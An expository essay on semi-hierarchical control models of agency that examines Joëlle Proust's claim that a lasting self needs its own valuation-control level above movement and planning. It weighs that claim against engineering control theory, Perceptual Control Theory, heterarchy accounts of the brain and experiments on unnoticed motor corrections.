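# Semi-hierarchical control models of agency, and whether a self-model needs its own control level

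## Control loops, predictions and levels

Control models of agency treat acting, planning and thinking as processes that an agent regulates, somewhat as an autopilot regulates an aircraft's heading. The agent issues a command, predicts the result, and compares the prediction with what happens. Most of these models contain several such cycles, with fast ones for the muscles and slower ones for plans. In *Thinking of oneself as the same*, the philosopher Joëlle Proust (2003) called this arrangement a semi-hierarchy because the higher cycles rely on the lower ones, but each can also work partly alone. She argued that a self that lasts over time requires a further cycle, above movement and planning, in which the agent revises her own dispositions and values. It is not obvious that such a level exists, since an agent may well have a model of itself without a separate mechanism for using it, and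 it is hard to tell whether an agent has both or only the model.

### Feedback, delay and prediction

The simplest control cycle uses feedback alone. A sensor measures the current state of something, a controller subtracts that from the desired state, and the difference (the error) determines the corrective command. A thermostat does this with room temperature. Feedback control works whatever caused the error, so the thermostat responds the same way to an open window and a cold night. But it can respond to an error only after the sensor has registered it. Feed-forward control avoids this delay by converting a desired change directly into a command without using the sensor, so it is fast but cannot deal with anything unexpected.

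Feedback delay matters a good deal in bodily movement. Suppose a hand moves toward a cup at 50 cm/s, and visual feedback arrives 100 ms late. The hand travels 5 cm before the agent can see any error. If the agent stops the hand when it appears level with the cup, the hand is already 5 cm past it. A delay of 100 ms is realistic, if a little short. Miall, Christensen and colleagues (2007), in *Disruption of State Estimation in the Human Lateral Cerebellum*, put the delay in using vision to correct a movement at about 100 to 300 ms, and a recent model of reaching, in *Involuntary feedback responses reflect a representation of partner actions*, uses 110 ms.

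An agent can offset much of the effect of sensor delay by predicting the result of its own command. Campbell, Lin and Krapp (2025), in *A control engineering perspective on the advantages of efference copies*, measured the benefit in simulation. They took 36 simulated systems with sensor delays of 0, 50 or 100 ms and timed how long each took to settle within 2% of a new target state. With pure feedback, the mean settling time rose from 0.79 s with no delay to 1.18 s with a 100 ms delay. A design modelled on insects, which combines a feed-forward command with a prediction of the sensor readings, averaged 0.20 s.

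The algebra shows where the gain comes from. Write $P$ for the body, $H$ for the sensors (delay included), $C_1$ for the feedback controller, $C_2$ for the feed-forward controller and $F$ for the prediction. Each letter stands for the rule by which that component turns its input into its output, and in the notation engineers use these rules multiply like numbers. The ratio of the actual state $X$ to the desired state $X_0$ is then

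$$\frac{X}{X_0} = \frac{C_2P + FC_1P}{1 + HC_1P}$$

An accurate prediction of the sensor's response to the command is $F = C_2PH$. With this substitution, the numerator becomes $C_2P(1 + HC_1P)$, so the fraction reduces to $C_2P$, which doesn't depend on the sensor or its delay. This holds only for changes the agent intends. The prediction doesn't include gusts of wind, and against gusts the designs that Campbell and colleagues compared perform about equally well, because all of them have to wait for the sensor.

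Miall and colleagues produced something close to the cup example in people. Their participants moved a hand slowly to the right, without seeing it, until a sound told them to reach quickly for a remembered target. On half the trials, just before the reach began, the experimenters applied magnetic pulses over the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that many researchers think predicts the results of movements. The pulses turned the initial direction of the reach by about 5 degrees, as expected if people had planned it from the hand's position 138 ms earlier, about 4 cm back. The error reversed when the hand had been moving left and nearly disappeared when it had been still. The pulses also startled people into reacting about 90 ms sooner, but this probably doesn't explain the error, because startling noises sped up reactions by nearly as much without changing the direction of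 the reach.

### One loop, step by step

In the cup example, the goal is to have the hand at the cup. A controller (often called an "inverse model" in this literature, because it works backward from a wanted result) turns the goal into a motor command. The command goes to the muscles, and a copy of it, the efference copy, goes to a forward model, which predicts the command's effects before any feedback arrives. Campbell and colleagues use "efference copy" only for the signal that cancels the expected sensation, but below it has its older meaning, a copy of the command itself.

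A comparator then measures the mismatch between two signals. Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith (2002), in *Abnormalities in the awareness of action*, describe one comparison before the movement and another after it. Before the movement, the comparator compares the predicted outcome with the desired one. If the forward model predicts that the hand will stop 2 cm short, the controller can change the command before any visual feedback arrives. Afterwards, the comparator compares predicted feedback with actual feedback. Suppose the forward model predicted that the current feedback would show the hand 10 cm along its path, but it shows 8 cm. Either something slowed the hand and the movement needs correcting, or the forward model is wrong and needs correcting.

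Blakemore and colleagues use the second possibility to explain why many amputees can at first "move" a phantom limb at will but later lose the ability. On their account, the brain still sends commands and the forward model at first predicts movement, but because no movement follows, the model gradually adapts until it predicts none. They also attribute delusions of control, in which patients feel that an outside force is making them move, to a faulty prediction in this loop.

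These components may not each correspond to a separate part of the brain. In *InFoRM*, de Graaf, Kloock and colleagues (2026) recorded reaching movements from twelve volunteers, computed the muscle activity and sensory signals that went with them, and trained artificial neural networks to reproduce both. A single network that generated both commands and predictions performed better than separate networks and used fewer resources. This does not show that brains work that way, but de Graaf and colleagues also point out that nobody has direct evidence for separate circuits. Campbell and colleagues have a related result. In theory, five other wirings of their insect controller should track a target identically, and they needed recordings from fly neurons to argue against three of them. An extra box in a diagram and good performance by a model are therefore both weak evidence for an extra mechanism.

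### Loops above loops

One loop can govern another by setting its target. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (2024) describes a common engineering pattern in which a decision layer sets the objectives, a planning layer works out a path that meets them, and a fast feedback layer keeps the machine on the path. The feedback layer needs only the next stretch of path, not the mission. The layers also differ in their models. In *Layered Multirate Control of Constrained Linear Systems* (2025), a slow planner uses a simple model of the system, while a fast tracking controller uses a detailed one. The planner may therefore produce a plan the machine cannot follow. The remedy is to translate the limits of the lower layer into limits on the plan.

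In a strict hierarchy, each layer interacts only with the layers directly above and below it. In the textbook chapter *Agent Architectures and Hierarchical Control*, a layer receives percepts from the layer below and commands from the layer above. From these and its own stored state, it computes a summary for the layer above, commands for the layer below, and its own next state. If the top layer stops, no new goals reach the bottom, and if the bottom layer stops, the rest can neither sense nor act. Separate loops are the opposite case. The reflexes that set pupil width and keep a person upright operate in the same body, but neither sets the other's target.

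Proust's semi-hierarchy lies between the two. In her examples, a person can imagine doing something without doing it, and can also act without thinking about how she does it or whether it fits her long-term goals. Others have proposed similar structures. Perceptual Control Theory, which holds that organisms act to control what they perceive, arranges its feedback loops in what *Control of perception should be operationalized as a fundamental property* (2011) calls a "dissociable hierarchical network". *Hierarchical motor control in mammals and machines* lists partial autonomy among the core principles of good design, since a lower system that mostly runs on its own greatly reduces the need for demanding supervision by the higher one.

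From here on, a control level is a command-and-predict loop that has its own target and can run or fail at least partly independently of the other loops. This independence comes in degrees, and the term covers only loops with enough of it to matter.

### Monitoring one's own mind

The loops above regulate limbs and machines. In *Metamemory*, the psychologists Nelson and Narens (1990) applied the same scheme to thinking. They split cognition into an object level, where remembering and learning happen, and a meta level, which contains a working model of the object level. Monitoring carries information up to the meta level and keeps the model current. Through control, the meta level starts an activity at the object level, lets it continue, or ends it. The object level has no model of the meta level.

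Their example is a student preparing for an exam. She decides how well she needs to know each item, studies it, judges how well she knows it, and keeps studying until her judgment meets that standard. This is a feedback loop that regulates the state of her memory instead of room temperature, and her judgment is the sensor, though not a very accurate one. In one of Nelson's experiments, people studied each item until they were sure they would get everything right, but then recalled only 49%. Nelson and Narens took such errors as a reason to study introspection more closely, because people use these judgments to guide what they do whether or not they are accurate.

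Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own cognitive activity. It is easy to confuse with metarepresentation, which is representing a mental state as a mental state, using concepts such as belief. A student who thinks "I believe I have forgotten this" is metarepresenting, but one who feels uneasy about an item and goes back to it may not be. The entry on metacognition in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a dispute over whether unease like the second student's counts as metacognition. One camp holds that uncertainty is metacognitive only if the thinker judges herself to be uncertain. The other holds that a feeling is enough, and points to 20-month-olds who turn to a caregiver for help when they cannot remember where a toy is, well before they talk about their own minds. The dispute matters for the self because far fewer creatures can have a control loop that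 needs concepts of mind than one that runs on feelings.

A self-model is an agent's internal representation of its own states, abilities or dispositions. This definition includes a forward model of one's own arm, and nobody doubts that this model belongs to the loop that moves the arm. The dispute is about richer self-models, such as a person's idea of how reliable her memory is or what sort of person she is.

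The sense of agency is the experience of producing an action or a thought. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes this experience from the facts about who did what, and from a person's considered judgment about those facts, because people can feel agency over things they didn't do and fail to feel it over things they did. A popular explanation is that the sense of agency comes from the comparator, so an action feels like one's own if the feedback matches the prediction. The same entry raises two difficulties. First, a perfect match yields an error of zero, and it is unclear how the absence of a signal could produce a positive experience. Second, some of the sense of agency seems to form after the action. When a key press causes a tone, people tend to perceive the press as slightly later than it was. If the tone is a likely result, this shift occurs even on trials without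 a tone, so prediction must be producing it. If the tone is less likely, the shift occurs only when the tone comes, so the perception of the press must have changed afterwards. The comparator probably explains part of the sense of agency but is unlikely to explain all of it.

### Three possibilities and four tests

A woman might correctly believe that she seldom finishes what she starts. This belief, part of her self-model, could relate to her control loops in three ways.

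The belief may be only a description, which she can report to a friend but which changes nothing she does. Nelson and Narens allow for this case with a "spylike" mechanism, which receives information about a system but has no control over it. The belief may also sit at the top of a loop she already has. When she plans a project, she allows for her habit by setting an earlier deadline, but the target is still the project, and the belief is one more fact her planning takes into account. Or the belief may belong to a loop of its own. She sets out to become someone who finishes things, expects that working with a partner will change the habit within six months, and then checks whether it has. The target is now her own disposition. She could express the belief in the same words in all three cases, so we can't tell them apart by the content of her self-model.

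There is no agreed way to decide whether a self-model needs its own control level. This report uses the following four tests so that evidence from patients, animals and machines can be applied to the same question. None of the researchers discussed here proposed them as a set.

1. Own target: does the supposed level have a target of its own, and does it predict whether its commands will reach that target?
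2. Running alone: can it run while the other levels idle?
3. Failing alone: can it break down while the others go on working?
4. Separate information: does it use information that the others lack?

The own-target test does the most to rule out mere description, but it is easy to apply too generously, because one can imagine a target for anything, even a river flowing to the sea. Better evidence is that the agent notices when something pushes it off target and compensates. The test of running alone comes directly from Proust's definition of a semi-hierarchy. But ordinary planning also runs while the body is still, so the test would indicate a separate self level only if the planning loop were idle too.

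Showing that something can fail alone requires what neuropsychologists call a dissociation, a finding that one capacity is changed or lost while another is preserved. A dissociation in one direction is limited evidence for two mechanisms, because if self-assessment is simply harder than moving a hand, any general damage may show up there first. The case is much stronger if other patients show the reverse pattern. As for separate information, *Hierarchical motor control in mammals and machines* lists the routing of different information to different subsystems as another of its core principles, so genuine levels should pass this test. But a mere description can also pass, since it may contain information that no other part of the system has.

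If the woman's belief is only a description, it should fail the own-target test however much information it contains. If it is the top level of her planning loop, it will affect what she does, but it should have no target apart from the plan and should become inactive when she stops planning. It should keep correcting her habits when she has no project only if it has its own control loop.

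## Proust's three levels: movement, plans and values

Proust came to her third level from an old philosophical problem, not from engineering. A person changes throughout her life but remains one person, and she knows this about herself. Proust wanted to explain what this lasting self consists in and how a person can recognise it as her own, without assuming a self at the start.

### Recognising oneself across time

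For Proust, a woman who remembers visiting the castle at Versailles must not only be the person who visited, but also know that she is. Someone who reads an old diary entry without realising that she wrote it learns facts about herself, but doesn't know that they are about her. Proust's own example is a computer that displays "I need help" and later "I found three answers to your query", with no representation of itself to connect the two uses of "I". The philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda wrote "I*" for the stronger use, in which the thinker recognises that she is the person the thought describes.

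This recognition connects at least two times, so no single moment of perceiving or acting can supply it. The remaining candidate is memory, which John Locke used to explain personal identity in the seventeenth century. On his account, a person extends back as far as she can consciously remember what she did and perceived. Thomas Reid objected in 1785 with the case of an old general who remembers being a brave officer. The officer remembered being whipped as a boy for stealing apples, but the general has forgotten it. Locke's rule then implies that the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general is not the boy, which is a contradiction. The usual repair requires only a chain of overlapping memories between the general and the boy, so that no single memory has to span the whole life.

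A more serious fault is circularity. A memory theory has to exclude false memories, but the obvious requirement, that a man truly remembers a whipping only if he himself received it, assumes the identity that the theory should explain. Sydney Shoemaker avoided this by starting from apparent memory, the impression of having lived through an event "from the inside", which can be defined without mentioning whose experience it originally was. Someone can have this impression of Elizabeth II's coronation, though not of Charlemagne's.

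Shoemaker's repair does not solve the problem of duplication. Leibniz imagined a second earth whose inhabitants match ours exactly, memories included. God could tell each pair of twins apart by their positions in space but not by their memories. In the modern version, one person's memories are copied into several blank brains. Proust concludes that if we define a person by mental states that could be copied, we cannot determine how many persons there are. She raises the same objection to narrative theories, which define the self as the story a person tells about her life. But she thinks these theories are right that memory has a practical use, because people review their past to help decide what to do next.

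### Acting on one's own mind

Proust builds her own theory on this practical use of memory. A tennis player who wants to learn the half-volley watches others play it, adjusts her stance and practises until her body can do something new. In a mental action, the agent sets out to change something about her own mind. She may try to learn a subject, to become less easily hurt, or to finish a book before making a phone call. Proust also counts the smoker who allows himself one cigarette before lunch, so mental action doesn't require unusual abilities.

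Her term for the general ability is self-affection, where "affect" means "act upon" and has nothing to do with emotion. An agent has this ability if she can take new mental states or traits as goals and pursue them. The sense of being the same person over time then has two parts: the memory of having acted on oneself in this way, and the awareness of being able to do it again. Proust gives three conditions for being a self:

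- (a) The agent is capable of metacognition, which includes forming mental goals and revising her earlier preferences about them.
- (b) She forms overlapping memories of her earlier revisions.
- (c) She uses these abilities and memories to redirect her mental actions, so that past revisions enter into the planning of later ones.

The smoker meets all three if he remembers that last year's limit failed because he kept the packet on his desk, and this year leaves it at home. If he makes the same resolution every January with no memory of the last one, he fails (b) and therefore (c). Proust contrasts selves with "wantons", Harry Frankfurt's name for creatures that simply follow their impulses. A wanton can remember what it did and look after its body, but it doesn't monitor or revise its long-term dispositions. In 2003 Proust gave non-human primates as an example of wantons, although she later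 credited some animals with a form of metacognition that needs no concept of self.

Proust's answer to duplication is that each copy of a person would become a separate person as soon as it revised its beliefs to act in its own surroundings with its own body. This explains why there are two persons after the copying, but not which of them, if either, is the original, since both remember the original's revisions and can continue from them. In *Réponses à mes critiques*, a set of replies to three philosophers, Proust (2008) gives the stronger reason that nobody can copy a regulation, because it includes its whole context and develops in response to its own effects. That may well be true, but it is true of any control loop. Two identical thermostats in different rooms also run separate regulations, and so do the loops that move two people's arms. If a person is unique because their regulation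 runs in their own body, the movement level already makes them unique, and the argument doesn't support adding a level above planning.

Proust also considers the objection that her own theory is circular. When an agent commits herself to changing, it seems that her self must already exist to make the commitment. Proust replies that, strictly speaking, beliefs, desires, intentions and features of the environment cause actions, and agents don't. The self comes from the subset of these states that does the revising, and it decays if the revising stops. She doesn't identify the self with all of a person's mental states, because they change constantly, many people share them, and someone could copy them.

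The philosopher Stéphane Chauvier raised a version of the same objection. He argued that an agent who is aware that she can act on herself voluntarily must already think of herself as "I", and that if she acts on herself involuntarily, the person is not real. In her 2008 replies, Proust answers that the practical skill comes before the concept. Someone can learn to manage her memory by using the feelings that signal success or error, without any concept of herself as something that lasts. The control loop is already reflexive, because the same system issues the command and monitors its effects. Proust adds that the person is a representation that serves as the target of these changes, like the temperature setting on a thermostat, rather than the agent that makes them.

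These replies address who does the revising, but the circularity in Locke's theory concerned memory. Condition (b) requires memories of one's own earlier revisions, so it too needs a way to say whose revisions they were. Proust could borrow Shoemaker's apparent memories, but she would then have to admit that a copy's apparent memories of revising itself are as good as the original's. The link between the present self and the earlier one would again be copyable.

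### What each level does

After discussing what a self is, the article describes the mechanisms that could produce one. Each of Proust's levels has its own command-and-predict cycle, and each cycle predicts different consequences. Her example is someone who plans to become a pilot. The last column of the table extends this example to all three levels.

| Level | What it simulates | What it monitors | In the life of a pilot |
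|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Perceptual and motor control | The motor consequences of an action | Sensory processing in perception and movement | Holding the aircraft level in gusts |
| 2. Control of plans | Possible courses of action and their practical results | Progress toward a distant goal, until completion | Choosing a route and diverting around a storm |
| 3. Valuation control | Revisions of the agent's own capacities and dispositions, and their social consequences | Whether these revisions turn out as expected, in the light of long-term values | Becoming someone who stays calm in an emergency |

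Proust uses the example to show how the levels depend on one another. To become a pilot, a person has to bring herself to act and perceive as a pilot does, so the goal at level 3 must influence the other two levels. Level 1 also constrains the plan, which is realistic only if her eyesight is good enough. But once she can fly, she can do so without continuing to think of herself as a pilot, which is why the structure is called a semi-hierarchy. A loud noise can also seize her attention and interrupt her plans, whatever level 2 was doing, which a strict hierarchy would not allow.

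Level 3 is also much slower than the others. Proust mentions the gap between deciding to become a philosopher and getting the first signs of whether one is any good at it. That gap may be several years, whereas a delay of 100 ms is enough to make a hand miss a cup. A person who relied on feedback alone would find out that she had chosen badly only after building a career on the choice. Proust therefore gives level 3 a forward model. The agent models how her own dispositions will change, keeps track of her earlier revisions, and checks what happens against what she expected. The delay makes this check harder too. If the pilot is calmer after five years, the cause could be her efforts, her age, or five years without an emergency.

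An agent can know herself through either half of the cycle. The command side contains what she is trying to become, which Proust matches with the ideal self, and the monitoring side contains evidence of how she is doing, or the actual self. People can get both wrong. Some overestimate how well they plan, and some judge who they are from diplomas and the reports of friends. Even a wanton could sincerely describe long-term aims that don't influence anything it does. So by Proust's account, what people say about themselves is poor evidence that they have valuation control.

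Proust has changed her list of levels over time. In 2003 she used metacognition to distinguish level 3. In one of the 2008 replies she places it in the middle, between instrumental control (choosing means to ends) and an explicit effort to construct the person one wants to be. In another reply the highest of the three levels is social control, which depends on the contrast between oneself and other people. In each version the lower forms of control are nested within the higher ones, which Proust attributes to the architecture of the mind, not to one level describing another. The changes may only be refinements, but they suggest that she has drawn the boundaries by considering what each kind of control is for, since no measurement of independent loops required her to move them.

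### Does revision need its own loop?

Proust does not lay out her case for a third level step by step, but it comes to roughly this:

1. To know herself as the same over time, a person must revise her own dispositions, remember doing so, and use those memories in later revisions.
2. Deliberate revision is a form of control. The agent sets a change as her goal, predicts how it will go, and compares the prediction with the result.
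3. This control simulates and monitors long courses of revision, judged by values. It does not simulate or monitor movements or particular plans.
4. Control processes that simulate and monitor different things belong to different levels.
5. So there is a level of control above movement and planning.

Premise 1 is open to doubt, because a woman who has never tried to change anything about herself would still seem to know that she went to Versailles. Proust can consistently reply that this woman has memories but no self in the demanding sense. However, that reply leaves unanswered part of the original problem, which was how anyone recognises herself in a memory. Premises 2 and 3 plausibly describe what people do when they work on their character.

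The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which Proust never argues for and which is probably false as it stands. A navigation system can plan a route to Paris or to Rome without a separate device for each city. In the same way, a planning loop might take a dinner, a holiday or a bad habit as its target. The smoker sets a goal, chooses steps toward it and checks his progress, just as he would to organise a dinner. Proust also weakens the contrast when she says that most ordinary actions already require deliberation, emotional control and directed learning. If planning a dinner involves acting on one's own mind, then that cannot be what separates level 3 from level 2.

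Pacherie, in *Sense of Control*, also divides action into three levels, but with future-directed intentions at the top instead of values. Below them are present-directed intentions and motor intentions. Future-directed intentions come before the action, represent it as a whole, and usually leave out the details of the situation. An intention to become a calmer person could be a future-directed intention with a longer horizon than most, in which case it would need no further level.

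The way a planner ranks its options gives a better argument for a separate loop than the difference in subject matter does. A planner ordinarily ranks options by the agent's present preferences. Suppose a lawyer who cares a great deal about promotion is considering whether to care less. Judged by her desire for promotion, this is a terrible plan. If she goes ahead, something other than that desire must have decided the matter, and Proust's long-term values are an obvious candidate.

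But the lawyer may also care about seeing her children. A single planning loop that weighed both concerns could recommend that she work on her ambition, just as it could recommend that she move closer to the office. The case for another loop becomes stronger if something changes the weights on these concerns, checks whether the change was for the better, and keeps doing so between projects. Proust's argument shows that people need some way to do this, but leaves open whether they use a separate loop or the planning loop they already have.

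Valuation control, as Proust describes it, gives mixed results on the tests from the previous section. It has its own target by definition, and its memories of earlier revisions could be information that no other level uses, but its independence is less clear. She says that the represented self can be inactive or disturbed without altering ordinary perception and action, but that claim leaves out ordinary planning, the level from which valuation control most needs to be separate. She gives no example of valuation control running while planning is idle, and she says that level 3 presupposes level 2 because it relies on level 2 to put its models into practice. Her examples therefore show that the lower levels can work without the highest one more clearly than they show the reverse. A person in whom either planning or valuation failed while the other survived would be much better evidence of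 independence.

### Revision from outside the hierarchy

Perceptual Control Theory, the work of William Powers, separates two jobs that Proust gives to the same level. Its loops act to keep a perception near a reference value. Powers, Abbott and colleagues (2011), in *Perceptual Control Theory*, derive the steady state of such a loop. If $r$ is the reference, $p$ the perception, $D$ an outside disturbance and $G$ the loop gain (how strongly a signal affects itself on its way round the loop), then

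$$p = \frac{G}{1+G}\,r + \frac{K_iK_d}{1+G}\,D$$

where $K_i$ and $K_d$ are constants that convert the disturbance into a perceptual signal. With a gain of 99, the perception settles at 99% of its reference when nothing disturbs it, and a disturbance has only a hundredth of the effect it would have without feedback. The basic loop contains no forward model, so it can hold a target without predicting anything. It lacks the half of the cycle that Proust thinks a self needs in order to plan its own revision.

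Powers stacked these loops in eleven levels. From lowest to highest, they control intensities, sensations, configurations, transitions, events, relationships, categories, sequences, programs, principles and system concepts. Each level acts by setting reference values for the level below, and only the lowest produces muscle force. The self is a system concept, so it shares the top level with physics, government, religion and "Mom". Someone who controls her perception of herself as reliable would set a higher reference value for a principle such as keeping promises, which would change which programs she runs, and so on down to her muscles.

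The evidence for these particular levels is weak. Powers arrived at the eleven levels through detailed introspection, according to *Why Do We Need Computational Models of Psychological Change and Recovery*, which places self-worth and honesty toward the top. Powers and colleagues call the list tentative, especially the upper levels.

Powers and colleagues can test whether a person controls a perception by disturbing it and seeing whether she resists. Researchers who suspected that beavers build dams to quiet running water played the sound of rushing water through a loudspeaker, and the beavers piled mud on the loudspeaker. Powers and colleagues say the same test applies to a person's self-image. An experimenter might tell someone who thinks of herself as generous that she is rather mean, and see whether she tries to correct the impression. If she did, that would be stronger evidence than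 her word alone that her self-image passes the own-target test. But it would be evidence that she defends her self-image, whereas Proust's third level has to revise it.

In Powers's theory, revision comes from a "reorganization system" that stands outside the eleven levels and can alter any of them (Mansell, de Hullu and colleagues, 2023, *Living in the Loop*). It compares variables such as body temperature and blood glucose with values fixed by the genes. If one of them stays off target, the system makes random changes to the control loops until the error goes away. It does not represent what it is changing or why. The system is modelled on the bacterium *E. coli*, which tumbles into a new random direction when food becomes scarcer and keeps going when it becomes more plentiful.

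Blind search of this kind can be fairly efficient. Richard Marken and Powers had people steer toward a target on a screen when they could change direction only at random. Their average speed toward the target was up to 70% of that of someone moving in a straight line. A mechanism could therefore revise an agent's dispositions reasonably well without a self-model. This counts against inferring that an agent needs a control loop at the top because its dispositions need revision.

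But blind reorganisation doesn't explain deliberate change well. The smoker who leaves his packet at home didn't get the idea from a series of random changes, and the search for a new career has many more dimensions than a screen. Powers allowed that the process might not be entirely random, and his followers describe a way to steer it.

Suppose someone wants to be a good person, and takes this to mean being both firm and accommodating. She will keep finding that she cannot be both at once. Changing how she behaves in each quarrel won't help, because the conflict comes from the level that sets the two goals. In the therapy based on the theory, the therapist asks questions that move her attention up to that level, where reorganisation then happens. Mansell and colleagues present this as the way people resolve such conflicts. If they are right, something does influence where revision takes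 place, but it does so by directing attention and doesn't need to simulate the person she will become.

A more recent proposal, *Agency* (2024), places only the self at the highest level of control. It describes action as a set of nested control systems, ranging from stretch sensors in the muscles through reflexes to voluntary behaviour. Practised actions move to automatic levels, and a change of emotion or an unexpected event returns them to higher ones. The Self is the brain's model of the agent, and it reconsiders both means and ends when something activates it. Like Proust's level 3, it is inactive much of the time. But the Self simulates plans with the same neural systems that carry them out, and *Agency* calls it "a colloquy of command modules". If the self level relies on shared systems in this way, it could have a distinct role and still be unable to fail independently.

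### Unity with no one at the top

Proust draws a further reason for a single high level from an objection by David Velleman. According to Proust, Velleman observed in a discussion of Frankfurt that control over one's own behaviour can be reflexive without giving access to any single entity. A man who controls his temper and his spending exercises self-control in both cases, but this does not require one thing, the self, to be at work in both.

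Proust answers that something has to coordinate these separate efforts. Agents who live among others make commitments, take on social roles and join in long plans, and they can't do this if their perceptions, intentions and thoughts conflict. She speculates that selves evolved under this pressure, as human memory grew and people began to commit themselves by what they said. The unity of the self then consists in the mind that revises being the same as the mind it revises.

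People need some coherence, and evolution plausibly favoured it, but it can arise without a control loop dedicated to producing it. In *Philosophy of Neuroscience*, Bechtel and Huang argue that the brain is mostly a heterarchy, a network of controllers with none in overall charge. Warren McCulloch introduced the term in 1945 for circular preferences, as when someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Howard Pattee later applied it to control in living things.

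Their examples include a small region of the hypothalamus that regulates the body's daily rhythm. The neocortex, supposedly the executive, cannot change this region's timing directly. It can only move the body into daylight, which then changes the timing. Bechtel and Huang expect such arrangements because evolution modifies existing systems, much as a programmer patches old code. A new connection survives if it helps the organism, whether or not it fits the hierarchy.

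They list several things that keep such a network coherent. Its controllers all get feedback from the same world. Hormones and other chemical signals spread widely and tell many controllers the same news. Neighbouring controllers influence one another, and the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, bring together rival assessments and help select one action. Bechtel and Huang compare this last process to voting. If three voters each have an 80% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the chance that the majority is right is

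$$0.8^3 + 3(0.8^2)(0.2) = 0.896$$

So a group can be more reliable than any of its members with nobody in charge.

The calculation assumes a question with a right answer, such as whether there is food on the left. It is less help in deciding what a person should value, because there may be no right answer and the voters' own standards need revising. It still weakens Proust's reply to Velleman, because a need for harmony no longer implies a level that provides it. A heterarchy can still contain a self-model. Bechtel and Huang think that people construct a concept of themselves from memories, traits they believe they have and norms they hope to live up to, and that this concept sometimes guides major decisions. At other times it loses to other controllers, as in their example of someone who resolves to leave a party by 11 pm but stays until 1 am. A public promise or a reward for leaving on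 time may strengthen the resolution next time.

Proust could accept nearly all of this, since her levels are also partly independent and the late guest is a fair example of someone acting without regard to her long-term values. She would disagree about what happens afterwards. On Proust's account, the guest has a loop that detects the failure, compares it with the person she was trying to become, and adjusts the next attempt. In a heterarchy there may be no such loop, only a self-concept that sometimes comes to mind and competes with everything else. One late night is consistent with both accounts. A guest who responded to each failure with a well-chosen correction, over months and in different areas of her life, would be better evidence for Proust, although a planning loop with a good memory might produce the same pattern.

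Another philosopher, Philip Gerrans, doubts that these processes have to involve the self. Gerrans (2003), in *The motor of cognition*, commented on Proust's article in the same journal, and Proust replied briefly in the same issue. *All the Self We Need* (Gerrans, 2015) presents his later position, which explains the feeling of being a self through emotion. In his account, the brain continually assesses what events mean for the organism's goals, and these assessments produce bodily feelings. Fear, for example, is how the organism senses its own response to danger. None of the assessments needs to represent a self, but the resulting feelings let people plan, remember and deal with others as though they were unified selves, so Gerrans calls self-awareness an almost inevitable illusion.

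His evidence comes from depersonalisation, in which people feel detached from their own bodies and experiences, and from the Cotard delusion, in which they say that they have died or do not exist. He argues that depersonalisation occurs when the brain predicts an emotional response that does not follow, and that a lack of emotion alone does not cause it. On his account too, the brain compares prediction with feedback, but it compares feelings, and the loss of self results from the mismatch.

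Gerrans agrees with Proust that a feeling tied to the present moment cannot make someone aware of lasting through time. In the section *Simulation, affective sampling, and the self*, he says that the organism must also assess its memories and its imagined future for their relevance to itself. He rejects what he calls the "Fat Controller", a real and substantial self that sits at the top and directs the rest. In her 2008 replies, Proust also denies that the person is a thing that acts, so she is closer to Gerrans than this label suggests. Unlike him, she keeps a self that serves as a target. If the smoker gives up cigarettes only because he wants healthy lungs, the goals and feelings in Gerrans's account are enough to explain it. Proust needs cases in which the smoker quits to become a different sort of person, and in which that aim affects what he does.

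## Skilled movement: corrections the agent does not notice

Proust's two lower levels are easier to test than her third. An experimenter can falsify a person's view of her own hand and learn within seconds where the hand went and where she thinks it went. If movement control and plan control are separate levels, people should sometimes correct errors without noticing the error or the correction. They do, but this alone doesn't show that there are two control loops, because a single loop could correct an error without the person being able to report the correction.

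### Where people think their hand went

Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998), in *Limited conscious monitoring of motor-performance in normal subjects*, asked 13 people to draw lines straight ahead on a graphics tablet. A mirror hid the hand and showed a line from a computer screen instead. On some trials the computer turned this line 2, 5, 7 or 10 degrees to the left or right, so to see a straight line, participants had to draw a slanted one. On a line 20 cm long, 10 degrees puts the hand about 3.5 cm to one side. The participants consistently compensated, but when asked after each trial which way their hand had moved, they greatly underestimated its deviation, and nine of the 13 misjudged even the direction. In a second session they answered by closing their eyes and drawing the line they thought they had made, and again did poorly.

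Fourneret and Jeannerod concluded that healthy people are not aware of the signals their own movements generate. The result may not require so strong a conclusion, because the feeling of where an unseen hand is turns out to be a poor guide. Evans, Taylor and Landy (2025), in *Implicit adaptation’s effect on sensorimotor and motor confidence*, measured how poor it is in 20 people who reached for a target without seeing their hand. The direction of the reaches varied with a standard deviation $\sigma_m$ of about 4.0 degrees, and the felt direction had an error $\sigma_p$ of about 7.2 degrees. If someone aims straight ahead and feels that her hand went $s$ degrees to one side, her best estimate of its true direction is

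$$\hat{e} = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_p^2}\,s \approx 0.24\,s$$

A hand that feels 10 degrees off is therefore probably only 2.4 degrees off, since a misleading feeling is more likely than such a bad reach. Even someone with full access to the feeling should therefore underestimate a real deviation. However, the formula assumes that she knows only where she aimed. The people at the tablet had also issued the commands that steered the hand to one side, and an efference copy of those commands would have indicated where the hand was going. This copy seems to have had little influence on their answers.

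The size of the displacement people notice depends a good deal on the task. In *Did I do that?*, Gaffin-Cahn, Hudson and Landy (2019) had five people, one of them the first author, make 4,000 reaches each. After each reach, a dot showed where the finger had landed, and participants said whether the computer had moved the dot. They detected displacements of at least 1.5 times the standard deviation of their own reaching errors. They seem to have suspected the computer whenever the dot was far from the target, and to have ignored where they felt their finger was.

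People who aren't looking for a trick miss much more. In *Exploring the time window for causal inference and the multisensory integration*, participants who believed the experiment was about attention and memory reported nothing odd about random rotations of up to 17.5 degrees. In *Cognitive Loading Affects Motor Awareness and Movement Kinematics but Not Locomotor Trajectories*, people walking through a virtual room accepted a false view of their path until it was off by about 15 degrees. They accepted deviations of 10 and 15 degrees more often when they had a second mental task to do.

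Kim, Darley and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating the behavioral and computational features of implicit motor learning*, measured correction and detection in the same 16 people. In one session, they occasionally rotated the cursor for a single reach and compared the next reach with the one before. After a rotation of only 1 degree, the next reach shifted by about half a degree in the compensating direction. In the other session, participants said after every reach whether the cursor had been off. They detected rotations reliably, by the researchers' standard (equivalent to about 69% correct), only at 3.6 degrees.

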